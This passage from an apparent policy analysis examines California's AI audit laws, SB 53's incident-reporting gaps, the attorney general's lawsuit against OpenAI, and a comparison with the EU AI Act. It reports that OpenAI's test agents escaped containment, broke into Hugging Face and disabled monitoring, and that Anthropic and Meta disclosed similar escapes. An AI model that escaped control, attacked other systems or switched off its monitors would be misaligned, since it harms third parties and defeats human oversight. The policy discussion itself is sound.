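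From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with Californian law must register with the state. Auditors must not have financial, business or employment interests that could be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must not assess their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible at the company for what is being audited must wait 12 months before joining the auditor's team. These rules would keep an organisation like Goodfire, which helps OpenAI correct its models, from auditing those corrections. They probably do not cover most of METR's work at Anthropic, because METR assesses risk rather than compliance with a Californian statute.

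SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations". California State Assembly staff called them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. Fathom, the nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act in Congress, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Under these laws, a company decides whether to be audited, and it would normally choose and pay the auditor. The independence rules limit which auditors it can choose, but the state does not choose for it. An audit report must include measures to fix problems, but a company that fails the audit can keep operating because the audit was not required. The main incentive to have an audit is that it can reduce the company's legal liability if its system later causes harm. This could reward careful companies. It could also let a company weaken a victim's case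 with a favourable report from an auditor it selected, and a voluntary measure would then replace some accountability in court.

California has been stricter with companies that operate companion chatbots. A law signed the day after the two audit bills requires independent child safety audits of these companies, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state therefore already accepts that some AI companies should not decide whether to be audited.

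Newsom may take frontier developers in the same direction. On 18 September he ordered agencies to bring some auditing deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. An evaluator with such state backing would resemble a bank examiner more closely than METR does now.

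### The attack that California's law did not cover

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED explained that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers report even those incidents to the state, not to the public. A company whose customer data is stolen in California has a stricter duty to inform the public than one whose AI agents break into another company.

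Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI then disclosed its own part in it. No AI safety law had required either company to disclose the most serious AI incident of the year. KQED pointed out that nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older kinds of law. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that its testing created a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from its test environment and failed to follow its own internal policies.

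Under the first claim, voluntary safety statements have a legal consequence that the companies making them may not have intended. OpenAI did not have to assure the public that it tested its models securely, but once it did, the state could argue that the assurance was false. Bonta also cites as evidence OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

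OpenAI cites its disclosures in its defence. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. He also objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic too.

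Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has told the state. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

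If Bonta's account is right, METR's three investigators, who had no legal powers, saw more of OpenAI's records in six days than the attorney general has so far obtained with subpoenas in several weeks. But OpenAI could have refused METR access, while a court can order it to answer the state.

The penalties may matter less than the orders Bonta wants, which would require OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. No court has ruled on the claims.

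The state has reasons to avoid damaging the industry. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it for Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI. His office had also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the new laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

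A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already ordered seven technology companies in 2025 to explain how they protect children who use chatbot companions, according to Faegre Drinker.

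### What legislation changed

The five questions about control have different answers once a framework becomes a legal duty, but the answers depend on the law.

| Question | Voluntary framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The company. | The law defines catastrophic risk. The company sets the thresholds. | The Code names four kinds of risk. The company sets the thresholds. |
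| Who controls access? | The company. | Mostly the company, which must send the state incident reports and quarterly summaries. | The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model. |
| Who decides on publication? | The company. | The company must publish its framework. Incident reports go to the state. | The company publishes a summary. The Commission can see more. |
| What must follow a bad finding? | Whatever the company decides. | The company must do what its framework promises or risk a fine. | The company must reduce the risk. The Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw the model. |
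| Who can change or end it? | The company. | The company can revise its framework but must explain material changes. Only legislators can end the duty. | The same, with EU legislators in charge. |

California's law shifted the most control on the last question, because a company can no longer abandon its framework, and the least on the first, because the company can still write a framework that will rarely constrain it.

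### Whether a weak duty can be tightened

Critics of these laws worry that they lock in a low standard. Companies helped shape rules that mostly require what the largest of them were already doing, and legislators can now say they have dealt with the problem. OpenAI wanted even weaker rules. In 2025, when SB 53 was before the legislature, it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or was working with the federal government's testing institute. Both were voluntary, so California would have accepted voluntary commitments in place of its own law.

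Defenders can reply that strengthening a weak duty is easier than creating a new one. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Later laws have gone further. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois required audits. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was a meaningful bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. He still thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, Pho reported.

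OpenAI's change of position also supports the defenders. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. No other major AI company had asked for changes to the law. Because the statute was already in force, OpenAI could propose a specific amendment to close the gap its own agents had exposed.

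The proposal is narrow, however. It defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That covers the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that disables OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended. It was also responding to an attack that had embarrassed it, so the episode is better evidence that incidents lead to stronger rules than it is that voluntary transparency does.

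So far, states have strengthened the law mainly by requiring more reporting and checking. None has stopped companies from choosing their own thresholds or let a regulator block a release, though SB 1047 would have come closer to doing so. The survey experiments raised the possibility that voluntary measures build support for laws requiring the same measures but reduce interest in stricter ones. The states' laws fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with legislators passing whatever the governor would sign.

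Newsom's September order could break the pattern if its ideas for on-site verifiers and a kill switch become law. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that he left open the possibility of a special session on AI. But he leaves office in January, and his successor can withdraw the order without the legislature's approval.
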